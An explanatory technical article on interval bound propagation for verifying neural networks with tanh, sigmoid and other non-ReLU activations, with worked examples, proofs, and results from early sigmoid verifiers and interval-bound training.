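# Sound interval bound propagation for neural networks with tanh, sigmoid and other non-ReLU activations

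## Networks, activation functions and guaranteed bounds

Interval bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on the output of a neural network when each input may lie anywhere in a given range. It works one layer at a time, taking an interval for every number that enters the layer and returning an interval for every number that leaves it, wide enough to contain every value that can occur. *Verified SHAP* (2026) lists it among the simplest bound propagation techniques and gives its other name, interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic is older than computer science, and scientists have long used it to track how measurement errors accumulate (Albarghouthi, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021).

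### Networks and activation functions

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers without loops. Each layer receives a vector x and computes f(Wx + b). Training sets the weight matrix W and the bias vector b. Each entry of Wx + b is the pre-activation of one neuron, and the activation function f acts on each entry separately. The last layer usually has no activation function. If no layer had one, the network would be equivalent to a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant), however many layers it had.

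Three activation functions matter most here, and Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, define them as follows:

ReLU(x) = x if x > 0, and 0 otherwise

σ(x) = exp(x) / (exp(x) + 1)

tanh(x) = (exp(x) − exp(−x)) / (exp(x) + exp(−x))

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, has outputs from 0 upwards without limit. The sigmoid σ stays strictly between 0 and 1, and tanh strictly between −1 and 1. The two curved functions are really one function on different scales. Put 2x into the sigmoid, double the result and subtract 1, and you get (exp(2x) − 1) / (exp(2x) + 1). Dividing top and bottom by exp(x) turns this into tanh(x), so

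tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1.

Any bound on one of them therefore converts into a bound on the other.

### The verification question

Verification means determining whether every input in a given set X leads to an output in a given safe set Y. In this field, X is nearly always a box, meaning that each input coordinate has its own lower and upper limit.

The standard example is robustness, which Albarghouthi illustrates with images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Take an image c that the network classifies as a 7. The box is the set of all images x with c − 0.1 ≤ x ≤ c + 0.1 in each pixel. The network has one output score per digit, and the safe set contains the score vectors in which the score for 7 is the largest. An image in the box that gets any other label is a counterexample.

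Running the network on many images from the box cannot prove that the box contains no counterexample. The box contains infinitely many images, and even if each pixel could take only two values, there would still be 2^784 of them, about 10^236. Even a strong search can miss a counterexample, so failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks, with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations, to misclassify particular inputs chosen in advance and to resist attack everywhere else. They then searched for those inputs with strong methods, including a gradient-based attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. In 206 cases the attacks found no counterexample, although the box contained one. In two networks where they measured the distance, the planted inputs lay on average less than 0.001 from the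 boundary of correct classification, in boxes that extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction. These networks are artificial, and the result does not estimate how often ordinary networks have counterexamples that attacks miss.

### Sound, complete and tight

A bound is sound if it contains every value that the quantity can take. It may be too wide, but never too narrow. The word applies to verifiers as well: Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, call a verifier sound if the property really holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". (Isac and colleagues ask for more, namely that reports of violations be correct too.)

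Sound bounds are useful because proving safety does not require the exact set of outputs. If a larger set that contains all the outputs lies inside the safe set, so do the outputs; *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2017) states this as a lemma. If part of the larger set lies outside the safe set, the result is "unknown", because the network may never produce the values in that part.

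*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a complete verifier as one that produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Interval bound propagation on its own is sound but not complete.

The tightest sound interval for a quantity is the smallest one that contains all its values, and people call a bound tight when it comes close to that. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. For example, [0, 1] is a sound bound on the output of any sigmoid neuron, whatever its inputs, but it is usually too loose to prove anything useful.

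Bounds that are too narrow are worse than bounds that are too wide, because they can lead to a false proof rather than an "unknown". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field's annual competition gives 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong answer. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses a more elaborate form of bound propagation and supports tanh and sigmoid as well as ReLU.

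### Interval arithmetic

Two rules are enough to push a box through the weighted sum of a neuron. Suppose x lies in [l, u] and y lies in [l′, u′]. Adding the inequalities gives

x + y ∈ [l + l′, u + u′].

If x lies in [l, u], the bounds on cx for a fixed number c depend on the sign of c. If c is zero or positive, cx lies in [cl, cu]. If c is negative, multiplying reverses the inequalities, and cx lies in [cu, cl]. For example, if x lies in [1, 3], then −2x lies in [−6, −2]. Forgetting to swap the bounds would give [−2, −6], which is not a valid interval. In a sum of many terms, however, the same mistake can easily produce a plausible but wrong interval.

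If x is in [5, 10] and y is in [20, 30], the rules give [15 + 40, 30 + 60] = [55, 90] for 3x + 2y. If the second weight changes sign, 3x − 2y lies in [15 − 60, 30 − 40] = [−45, −10]. The lower bound now uses the upper end of y.

Sound steps also combine into a sound whole. If the input lies in its box, the outputs of the first layer lie in theirs, which makes the second layer's intervals valid, and so on to the end of the network. A small network, adapted from a toy example in Isac and colleagues, shows the full procedure:

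h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₃), y = 4σ(h₁ − h₂),

with all three inputs in [0, 1]. Can y ever fall in [0, 0.25] or in [0.5, 0.75]? Both differences of inputs lie in [−1, 1]. ReLU never decreases, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends, and h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 1]. Their difference lies in [−1, 1]. The sigmoid never decreases either, which puts σ(h₁ − h₂) between σ(−1) ≈ 0.269 and σ(1) ≈ 0.731, and y between about 1.076 and 2.924. Neither forbidden range is reachable. A few additions have covered infinitely many inputs.

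### The dependency problem

In this example the interval for y is exact, since the inputs (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) attain its two ends. Interval arithmetic does not guarantee this, because it treats h₁ and h₂ as if they varied independently, although both depend on x₂.

Interval arithmetic can give sound bounds that are far too wide because of the dependency problem. The simplest example is x − x for x in [0, 1], which is always 0. Interval arithmetic first computes that −x lies in [−1, 0] and then adds [0, 1] and [−1, 0], which gives [−1, 1]. The addition rule has to allow for every pairing of a value from one interval with a value from the other, including pairings such as 1 and 0 that no single x can produce.

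Interval bound propagation can also give loose bounds for sigmoid networks. The sigmoid satisfies σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1 for every x, so a network that adds the neurons σ(x) and σ(−x) always outputs 1. For x in [−1, 1], interval bound propagation computes the interval [0.269, 0.731] for each neuron and [0.538, 1.462] for their sum.

Interval bounds are exact for each first-layer neuron taken individually, because each input appears only once in the neuron's weighted sum, so some corner of the input box attains each bound. The bounds start to lose tightness when a later layer combines neurons that share inputs, as practically all neurons in a fully connected network do.

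Interval bound propagation gives tighter bounds on smaller boxes. The excess width shrinks along with the box, and *Verified SHAP* notes that the output is exact when the box is a single point. For example, splitting [0, 1] into halves tightens the bound on x − x to [−½, ½]. Splitting works well with a handful of inputs, but with 784 pixels, halving every side of the box once creates 2^784 smaller boxes, the same infeasible number as before.

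### Four properties of ReLU

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) observes that most proposed verification methods assume a special class of networks, typically ReLU networks. ReLU is convenient because it is monotone, its outputs are never negative, its graph consists of two straight pieces, and a computer evaluates it without rounding. A derivation or a piece of code can depend on any of these properties implicitly.

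Unstated assumptions of this sort have caused false proofs. Zhou and colleagues found one in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier, NeuralSAT. The code for average pooling, an operation that replaces patches of numbers by their means, relied on the unstated assumption that the size of a patch equals the step from one patch to the next. On networks where the two differed, it returned unsound bounds without warning. In one of their standard modes, both verifiers "proved" all ten false properties that Zhou and colleagues had planted in two such networks. The developers have since fixed the bug. It did not involve activation functions, but code that relies on an unstated property of ReLU can produce unsound bounds in the same way.

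A **monotone** function never decreases as its input grows, which is why the toy example could evaluate only the two ends of each interval. Some authors state this assumption explicitly. Liu and colleagues, for example, write that all activation functions in their survey are monotone. The bound formula in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) also requires monotonicity. For other activations, the method first rewrites the function as a difference of two non-decreasing functions, which can loosen the bounds. GELU, which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, needs this treatment. As x rises from far below zero, GELU falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 and then rises.

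ReLU outputs are never negative, so an upper bound on a weighted sum of them can leave out the terms with negative weights. For example, if a neuron computes 3h₁ − 2h₂ and both inputs are ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, dropping −2h₂ gives a valid upper bound of 3. With tanh, h₁ can be close to 1 while h₂ is close to −1, so the sum can come close to 5. The shortcut is then unsound, and the error is not visible in the formula.

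ReLU consists of two linear pieces, and bounds on a neuron's pre-activation often show that only one of them applies. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls a neuron active if its lower bound is above zero, so that ReLU passes the value through unchanged, inactive if its upper bound is zero or less, so that the output is 0, and unstable otherwise. A verifier can split each unstable neuron into its two cases, so n unstable neurons lead to at most 2^n problems in which everything is linear. Solving them may take very long, but the process always ends, and complete verification of ReLU networks depends on this. The developers of the verifier PyRAT describe its bounds as always sound, but its verification as complete only for ReLU-based networks (description reproduced in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition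 (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

Verification is NP-complete for networks with piecewise-linear activations, so it is hard but solvable. Curved activations can't be split into a finite list of linear cases. For a class of networks that includes sigmoid and tanh, Isac and colleagues proved that a verification procedure that always terminates with the right answer exists if and only if Tarski's exponential function problem has a positive solution. That problem, open since the 1950s, asks whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. In *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) give a new proof that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. In September 2026, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and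 Gravity* (2026) still described the existence of such an algorithm as a conjecture.

In practice, the obstacle is smaller than it sounds. *Verisig* (2018) argues that the question for sigmoid networks becomes decidable if every constraint is relaxed by a small fixed tolerance. A method that computes sound bounds also does not need to be complete, because it may return "unknown".

ReLU returns either 0 or its own input, so it needs no rounding, although the weighted sum before it does. Tanh and sigmoid require an exponential, and Manino, Farias and colleagues note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) that a widely used mathematical library does not always round such functions correctly.

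The other activations keep fewer of these properties:

- Sigmoid is monotone and never negative, but it is curved and its computed values carry rounding errors.
- Tanh is monotone, but it is curved, its computed values carry rounding errors, and its outputs can be negative because of the "− 1" in the identity that links it to sigmoid.
- GELU has none of the four.

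## First interval bounds for sigmoid networks, 1990s to 2012

Guaranteed bounds for sigmoid networks came before the verification of ReLU networks. In the mid-1990s, Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* described how to push intervals forwards and backwards through a trained sigmoid network to prove if-then rules about it. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) presented a safety verifier for sigmoid networks. The ReLU verifiers cited in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2018) all date from 2017 or 2018.

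Both early methods need a rule for the activation function and a rule for the weighted sum. Interval bound propagation consists of these two rules and a short induction that joins them.

### The endpoint rule

Let f be a monotone function, so that a ≤ b implies f(a) ≤ f(b). If x lies in [l, u], then l ≤ x ≤ u, and therefore

f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u).

Under the endpoint rule, a monotone activation f maps [l, u] to [f(l), f(u)]. The proof uses only monotonicity, so the rule holds even if f is curved, has a kink or takes negative values. No narrower interval is sound, because f attains both ends, at x = l and x = u. Xiang and colleagues use the rule for any monotone activation.

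A decreasing function g reverses the inequalities, so the ends swap places and [l, u] goes to [g(u), g(l)]. The sigmoid itself gives a good exercise in swapping. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) evaluates it in steps, as 1/(1 + exp(−x)), with interval arithmetic at every step. Negation is decreasing, so −x lies in [−u, −l]. The exponential is increasing, so 1 + exp(−x) lies in [1 + exp(−u), 1 + exp(−l)]. Taking the reciprocal of a positive number is decreasing again, which gives

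[1/(1 + exp(−l)), 1/(1 + exp(−u))] = [σ(l), σ(u)].

The two swaps cancel, and the result agrees with the endpoint rule.

### The sign split

A neuron's pre-activation is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, with fixed weights and with each xⱼ in its own interval [lⱼ, uⱼ]. The sign of each weight decides which end of [lⱼ, uⱼ] the lower bound needs. To handle a whole layer at once, split its weight matrix W into two. W⁺ keeps the positive entries and has zeros everywhere else, and W⁻ does the same for the negative entries, so that W = W⁺ + W⁻. For every x in the box,

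W⁺l + W⁻u + b ≤ Wx + b ≤ W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

This holds because multiplying l ≤ x ≤ u by non-negative entries preserves the order, so W⁺l ≤ W⁺x ≤ W⁺u. Multiplying by entries that are zero or negative reverses it, so W⁻u ≤ W⁻x ≤ W⁻l. Adding the two inequalities and the bias b gives the result. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, instead write the lower bound of each term as the minimum of wl and wu, which selects the correct endpoint for either sign of w and gives the same numbers.

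The sign of the weight alone determines which end of the activation's interval gives each bound, so the formula carries over unchanged from ReLU to tanh. For an activation in [−3, −1] and a weight of −2, the lower bound uses the upper end, −2 × (−1) = 2, and the upper bound uses the lower end, −2 × (−3) = 6. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that this rule no longer holds when the weight is itself an interval or when a network multiplies two activations, because both factors then have bounds.

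### From one layer to the whole network

Call the input box [l₀, u₀]. For each layer k from 1 to L, with weights Wₖ, biases bₖ and monotone activation fₖ, compute

l̂ₖ = Wₖ⁺lₖ₋₁ + Wₖ⁻uₖ₋₁ + bₖ and ûₖ = Wₖ⁺uₖ₋₁ + Wₖ⁻lₖ₋₁ + bₖ,

lₖ = fₖ(l̂ₖ) and uₖ = fₖ(ûₖ).

For every input in the box, the output xₖ of layer k lies in [lₖ, uₖ]. The proof is by induction on k. For k = 0, the claim is the assumption that the input lies in its box. If xₖ₋₁ lies in [lₖ₋₁, uₖ₋₁], then the pre-activation of layer k lies in [l̂ₖ, ûₖ] by the sign split, so xₖ lies in [lₖ, uₖ] by the endpoint rule.

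Different layers may use different activations, and a last layer without one has fₖ(z) = z. Xiang and colleagues' printed formulas for a layer's output leave out the activation function, so they compute the pre-activation interval, [l̂ₖ, ûₖ].

The proof is easy to adapt. *BernBRS* (2026) uses the same induction and sign split for Bernstein networks, whose activations are polynomials, but replaces the endpoint rule with a different lemma.

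The formulas also show how fast the intervals can grow. Subtracting the lower bound from the upper gives

ûₖ − l̂ₖ = (Wₖ⁺ − Wₖ⁻)(uₖ₋₁ − lₖ₋₁) = |Wₖ|(uₖ₋₁ − lₖ₋₁),

where |Wₖ| contains the absolute values of the weights. Positive and negative weights therefore widen the interval equally and never cancel. The activation then multiplies the width by at most its steepest slope, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. Xiang and colleagues combine these steps into a bound for the whole network: the output width is at most the input width times the steepest slope once per layer times the product of the norms of the weight matrices. One suitable norm is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron. In a sigmoid network with sums below 4, the intervals shrink from layer to layer, while larger weights can make them grow exponentially with depth until the sigmoid flattens out and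 caps them.

### A worked example with tanh

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1] and the network

h₁ = tanh(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = tanh(x₁ + x₂), y = h₁ − h₂.

The sign split puts x₁ − x₂ in [−1, 1] and x₁ + x₂ in [0, 2]. With tanh(1) ≈ 0.762 and tanh(2) ≈ 0.964, the endpoint rule gives h₁ in [−0.762, 0.762] and h₂ in [0, 0.964]. The weight of h₂ in the output is −1, so the lower bound of y takes the upper end of h₂, and the upper bound takes the lower end:

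y ∈ [−0.762 − 0.964, 0.762 − 0] = [−1.726, 0.762].

The true range is [−1.523, 0]. Since x₂ is never negative, x₁ − x₂ never exceeds x₁ + x₂, so h₁ never exceeds h₂ and y is at most 0. Raising x₂ lowers h₁ and raises h₂, so y is smallest when x₂ = 1. There, the slope of y in x₁ is the slope of tanh at x₁ − 1 minus its slope at x₁ + 1. Tanh is steeper closer to zero, so this difference is never negative, and the minimum is at x₁ = 0, where y = −2 tanh(1) ≈ −1.523.

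The dependency problem causes the gap between the two intervals. Reaching −1.726 would require x₁ = 0 for h₁ and x₁ = 1 for h₂ at the same time.

Now pair the bounds wrongly, lower with lower and upper with upper. This gives −0.762 − 0 = −0.762 and 0.762 − 0.964 = −0.202. The interval [−0.762, −0.202] looks respectable, since its ends are in the right order and it is pleasantly narrow. It is also unsound, as every corner of the input box shows:

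| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | −0.762 | 0.762 | −1.523 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.964 | −0.964 |

All four outputs lie outside the false interval. Comparing computed bounds with the network's outputs at a few corners takes little computation and can catch a mistake of this size.

The correct interval is enough to prove that y never exceeds 1, but not that y never exceeds 0.5, which is also true. Cutting the input box into four quarters is enough to prove this too, because the upper bounds on the quarters are 0.462, 0.299, −0.299 and −0.462, all below 0.5.

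### What oddness adds

Tanh is odd, meaning that tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). For any odd activation f, the smallest value of f(w·x + b) over a box is minus the largest value of f(−w·x − b) over the same box. A proof or program for the upper bound therefore also gives the lower bound, after flipping the signs of the weights, the bias and the result. Cheng and colleagues benefit from this symmetry with arctan, which is also odd and monotone. Between −1 and 1 they approximate arctan(z) by πz/4 + 0.273z(1 − |z|), with an error below 0.0038. The approximation is odd too, so an error bound for positive z also holds for negative z.

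Oddness also keeps symmetric intervals symmetric, because [−r, r] goes to [−f(r), f(r)]. If the input box is symmetric about zero and all biases are zero, every interval in the network is symmetric, and a single vector of half-widths per layer describes them all:

rₖ = f(|Wₖ|rₖ₋₁).

In the worked example, inputs in [−1, 1] would put h₁ and h₂ both in [−0.964, 0.964] and y in [−1.928, 1.928]. Wrong pairing also causes the worst error here, because lower minus lower and upper minus upper are both 0, so the false interval for y would shrink to the single point 0.

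Because tanh is odd, −tanh(x₁ + x₂) equals tanh(−x₁ − x₂). Writing it this way makes y a plain sum, so its lower bound is the sum of the terms' lower bounds. The negative weights still require swapping bounds, but one step earlier, when computing −x₁ − x₂, and the result is again [−1.726, 0.762].

Oddness does not make the endpoint rule sound either. Sine is odd, but it is 0 at both ends of [−π, π], so the rule would return [0, 0] when the true range is [−1, 1]. The rule works for sine on [−π/2, π/2], where sine is monotone, and it works everywhere for sigmoid and ReLU, although neither is odd. Activations that rise and fall need other rules. The sigmoid's own symmetry, σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, allows the same mirroring around 1/2.

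### Validity interval analysis

Thrun wanted readable rules of the form "if the input lies in this box, the class is C", and a proof that the network obeys them. His method, validity interval analysis, works by contradiction. Suppose the network assigns class C when its output is above a threshold θ. To test a rule, the method restricts the inputs to the rule's box and the output to [0, θ], which contradicts the rule. All other neurons start with the interval [0, 1], the full range of the sigmoid. The method then shrinks the intervals as far as possible. If they become inconsistent, the rule holds for every input in the box.

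The shrinking handles one layer of weights at a time:

1. Turn each interval [a, b] on a neuron's activation into an interval on its pre-activation, [σ⁻¹(a), σ⁻¹(b)], where σ⁻¹(y) = ln(y/(1 − y)). This is the endpoint rule for the inverse sigmoid. Thrun notes in a footnote that the step assumes a monotonic activation.
2. The pre-activation is a weighted sum, so these intervals are linear constraints on the previous layer's activations. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, can now take over.
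3. In the forward phase, find the smallest and largest possible value of each pre-activation, apply the sigmoid to both, and keep the new bounds if they are tighter.
4. In the backward phase, find the smallest and largest possible value of each activation in the previous layer, and again keep any improvement.

The procedure repeats this over all layers. It converges because an interval can only shrink or stay the same.

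With no information about the output, the first forward pass is the same as interval bound propagation, because its only constraints are the box itself and a linear expression over a box is largest at the corner that the sign split picks. The method improves on interval bound propagation by working backwards from an assumption about the output. In the tanh example, if y were at least 0.5, h₁ would have to be at least 0.5, since h₂ is at least 0. Likewise, h₂ would have to be at most 0.262, since h₁ is at most 0.762. Inverting tanh then gives x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.549 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.268, which is impossible when x₂ is not negative. This proves that y is below 0.5 without splitting the box.

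With a threshold of 0.1, the first pass finds no contradiction but lowers the upper bound on h₁ from 0.762 to 0.662. Each further pass lowers it by another 0.1 until the contradiction appears. *BernBRS* still uses a form of this test. It intersects each neuron's propagated interval with a required one, and an empty intersection proves that no input meets the requirements.

Thrun tested the method on a robot arm with five joints, mounted on a table. A network learned from 8,192 examples to predict the position and angle of the arm's tip, and a configuration counted as safe if the tip stayed above the table. According to the paper, the network had four inputs, five hidden neurons and four outputs, although five inputs would fit the five joints better. He started from a random joint configuration, enlarged a box around it for as long as he could prove the rule, and repeated this wherever no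 earlier rule applied.

Some rules were surprisingly general. One proved that a configuration is safe whenever the second joint angle is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°, regardless of the other three angles. This rule alone covered 17.1% of the space. Coverage then grew slowly. The first 100 rules covered 47.8% of the space, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and 10,000 rules covered 84.4%. (Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover more than half, which is inconsistent with his table.) The provable boxes became very small near the boundary between safe and unsafe configurations, and no finite number of boxes can fill the space up to a curved boundary.

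He acknowledged that each proof takes many runs of linear programming, which can be slow, and that treating the layers separately leaves the intervals wider than necessary, so the method can miss true rules. Some difficulty is probably unavoidable, at least for more expressive rules. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that when rules can describe sets using combinations of linear inequalities, the decision problems it studies are co-NP-hard even for ReLU networks, so no efficient algorithm is likely to solve all cases.

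### Pulina and Tacchella's verifier

Pulina and Tacchella asked whether the output stays within given limits for every input in a box, which is closer to today's question. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had investigated formal verification of such a learned function before. They did not cite Thrun, whose method appears in surveys of a different field, such as *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023). In *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018) date the first attempts at rigorous verification to the early 2000s, motivated mainly by avionics, and call Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 paper seminal. That judgement seems fair, though Pulina and Tacchella are among the survey's co-authors.

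Their tool, NeVer, uses HySAT for the search, an existing solver for formulas that combine logic and arithmetic. They wanted to pass it only logical combinations of linear constraints, so they replaced the sigmoid with a staircase of boxes. The sigmoid is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 over a step of length p. NeVer encloses σ on an interval by rounding both ends down to multiples of p, evaluating σ there, and adding p/4 to the upper value. For p = 0.5, the interval [0.3, 0.7] rounds to [0, 0.5], which gives the bounds 0.5 and 0.622 + 0.125 = 0.747. The endpoint rule would give the narrower interval [0.574, 0.668]. In the far tails, the staircase uses [0, p/4] and [1 − p/4, 1].

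The enclosure is sound because the sigmoid is monotone and never steeper than 1/4. If HySAT finds no inputs that make the staircase network leave the limits, the real network is safe. If it finds some, NeVer runs the real network on their midpoint. If the real network also leaves the limits, NeVer stops and reports "unsafe". Otherwise, it divides p by 1.1 and tries again with a finer staircase.

The test case was an industrial robot arm, the PUMA 500. The network took six joint angles and predicted the position of the arm's end along one axis, using three hidden neurons. In its 141 training examples the position always lay within 0.35 m of the centre. By ordinary standards the network was good, with a typical error of 0.024 m. NeVer's results were less comforting:

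| Limits to prove | Result | Attempts | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 m | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 s |
| ±0.450 m | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 s |
| ±0.550 m | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 s |
| ±0.575 m | safe | 11 | 6.16 s |
| ±0.600 m | safe | 1 | 0.79 s |
| ±0.650 m | safe | 1 | 0.80 s |

Some joint angles therefore make the network predict a position more than 0.55 m from the centre, but none can make it predict one beyond 0.575 m. The guaranteed limits are quite close to the network's actual range, but 64% wider than the intended limits.

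Pulina and Tacchella then used the false alarms to repair the network. They added one to the training data, labelled with the correct position from a simulator, and retraining lowered the provable limits to ±0.4 m. Adding a second false alarm lowered them to ±0.355 m. Adding random examples instead gave limits of ±0.47 to ±0.6 m in the first round and ±0.4 to ±0.56 m in the second. An automatic version, which used the network's own output instead of the simulator's, reached ±0.45 m. Pulina and Tacchella had no theoretical explanation for the effect and warned that retraining on an extra example could also make the provable limits worse.

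Greater precision made proofs much slower. With three hidden neurons, HySAT proved the easy limits of ±0.65 m in 0.13 seconds at p = 0.5, about 30 seconds at p = 0.05, and 27 hours at p = 0.005. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) compared the leading solvers of this type on such networks and described the problem as "an outstanding challenge". According to Xiang and colleagues, the approach could handle at most 20 hidden neurons. In *NeVer2*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2024) compare the tool's successor with α,β-CROWN and other current verifiers.

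Xiang and colleagues got further without a solver of this kind, using the endpoint rule, the sign split and repeated halving of the input box. Their algorithm halves a box only if its output interval touches the unsafe region. On a random network with five hidden layers of ten neurons, it needed 4,095 boxes and 21 seconds, while one of their earlier methods, which divides the input space evenly, needed 111,556 boxes and 294 seconds. They also trained a sigmoid network with 400 inputs and 25 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. For all 5,000 images in their set, they proved that changing the nine pixels in the top-left corner by up to 0.5 each could not alter the predicted digit. One of these proofs took 512 bisections, about as many as are needed to halve each of the nine pixel ranges once.

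## Training networks to have tight interval bounds, from 2018

Interval bounds are too loose to prove much about most deep networks. In 2018, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks to have tighter bounds, which they computed at every training step (*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*). Their formulas cover any monotone activation, but almost all later experiments use ReLU, so there is little evidence on tanh and sigmoid.

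### Why intervals looked too loose

Intervals can grow exponentially with depth, as follows from the width formula. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) attribute this growth to the wrapping effect and show that the effect produces poor bounds even when the activations are linear.

A layer that rotates the plane by 45° is a simple example:

y₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, y₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

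If both inputs lie in [−1, 1], the layer rotates this square by 45° into a diamond. Interval bound propagation can only store boxes, so it encloses the diamond in the box [−√2, √2] × [−√2, √2]. A second rotation turns the diamond back into the original square, but the computed box grows to [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. After eight such layers, every point is back where it started, but the intervals are 16 times too wide.

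Earlier studies had therefore concluded that provable robustness needed tighter bounds that took more computation. But how loose interval bounds are depends on the weights. If no weight in the network is negative and the activations are monotone, every neuron reaches its lower bound at the lower corner of the input box and its upper bound at the upper corner, so the intervals are exact at any depth. Since some networks have tight interval bounds, training can be used to look for them. Gowal and colleagues trained a small ReLU network with three hidden layers on 13 points in the plane. Its intervals were very loose at first and tightened during training.

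### The midpoint-radius form

Training needs bounds for every example at every step, so they must be cheap. The sign split takes four matrix products per layer: W⁺l, W⁻u, W⁺u and W⁻l. Writing each interval in midpoint-radius form halves that. Let

μ = (l + u)/2 and r = (u − l)/2,

so that l = μ − r and u = μ + r. Substituting these into the lower bound of the sign split gives

W⁺(μ − r) + W⁻(μ + r) + b = Wμ + b − (W⁺ − W⁻)r = Wμ + b − |W|r.

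The upper bound is the same with a plus sign. The layer therefore maps the centre μ to Wμ + b, as it would an ordinary input, and the radius r to |W|r. Computing both takes two matrix products.

For a monotone activation, a program converts the centre and radius back to the endpoints l and u, applies the activation to each, and converts the results to a centre and radius for the next layer. Applying tanh to the centre alone can give the wrong centre. In the earlier worked example, h₂ has the pre-activation interval [0, 2], with centre 1 and radius 1. Its output interval is [0, 0.964], with centre and radius both 0.482, whereas tanh(1) is 0.762. The output of the other neuron, h₁, has centre 0 and radius 0.762. The network output y = h₁ − h₂ then has centre −0.482 and radius 0.762 + 0.482 = 1.244, which gives [−1.726, 0.762] as before.

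### Worst-case scores and the training loss

A classifier's raw output scores, one per class, are its logits. For an input with true class y, training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss,

ℓ(z, y) = ln(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y)),

where the sum runs over all the other classes i. The loss rises with every wrong logit and falls with the right one. Over a box of possible logits it is therefore largest when the true class has its lower bound and every other class its upper bound. Gowal and colleagues call these the worst-case logits, ẑ. Because the box contains all logits that the network can produce, ℓ(ẑ, y) is a guaranteed upper bound on the loss at any permitted input.

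Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "7" and "1", and gives an image of a 7 logits of 2.5 for "7" and 1.5 for "1". The loss is ln(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.313. If the bounds are [2, 3] for "7" and [0.5, 2.5] for "1", the worst-case logits are 2 and 2.5, with a loss of about 0.974. The bounds prove the label exactly when the worst-case loss is below ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so they do not prove it in this example.

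Bounding the differences between logits, instead of each logit separately, gives tighter bounds at the last layer with little extra computation. The predicted class depends only on these differences, and separate bounds ignore the neurons that the logits share. For example, suppose z₁ = 3h and z₂ = 2h − 0.5, with h in [0, 1]. Separate bounds allow z₂ − z₁ to reach 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. Subtracting the weights first gives z₂ − z₁ = −h − 0.5, which is at most −0.5, so class 1 always has the higher logit. Gowal and colleagues found that this step gave a small but consistent improvement.

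Their full training loss mixes the ordinary loss with the worst-case one:

L = κ ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) ℓ(ẑ, y).

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 1/2 during training. The perturbation radius ε, the most each pixel may change, starts at 0 and rises slowly to its target. At ε = 0 the worst-case logits equal the ordinary ones, so the loss is the usual one. At full ε an untrained network would have such wide intervals that the worst-case loss is hard to optimise. The slow increase in ε proved necessary, and a final training radius larger than the one used in testing often helped too.

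### Results in 2018

The verified error is the share of test images for which a verifier cannot prove that the network predicts the correct label throughout the box. Gowal and colleagues measured it on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and other datasets. The radii are for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset and radius | Earlier verified error | Verified error, exact solver | Verified error, intervals only | Ordinary error | Ordinary error, standard training |
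|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% | 2.92% | 1.06% | 0.65% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% | 8.21% | 1.66% | 0.65% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.11% | 49.98% | 55.88% | 29.84% | 16.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% | 68.44% | 50.51% | 16.66% |

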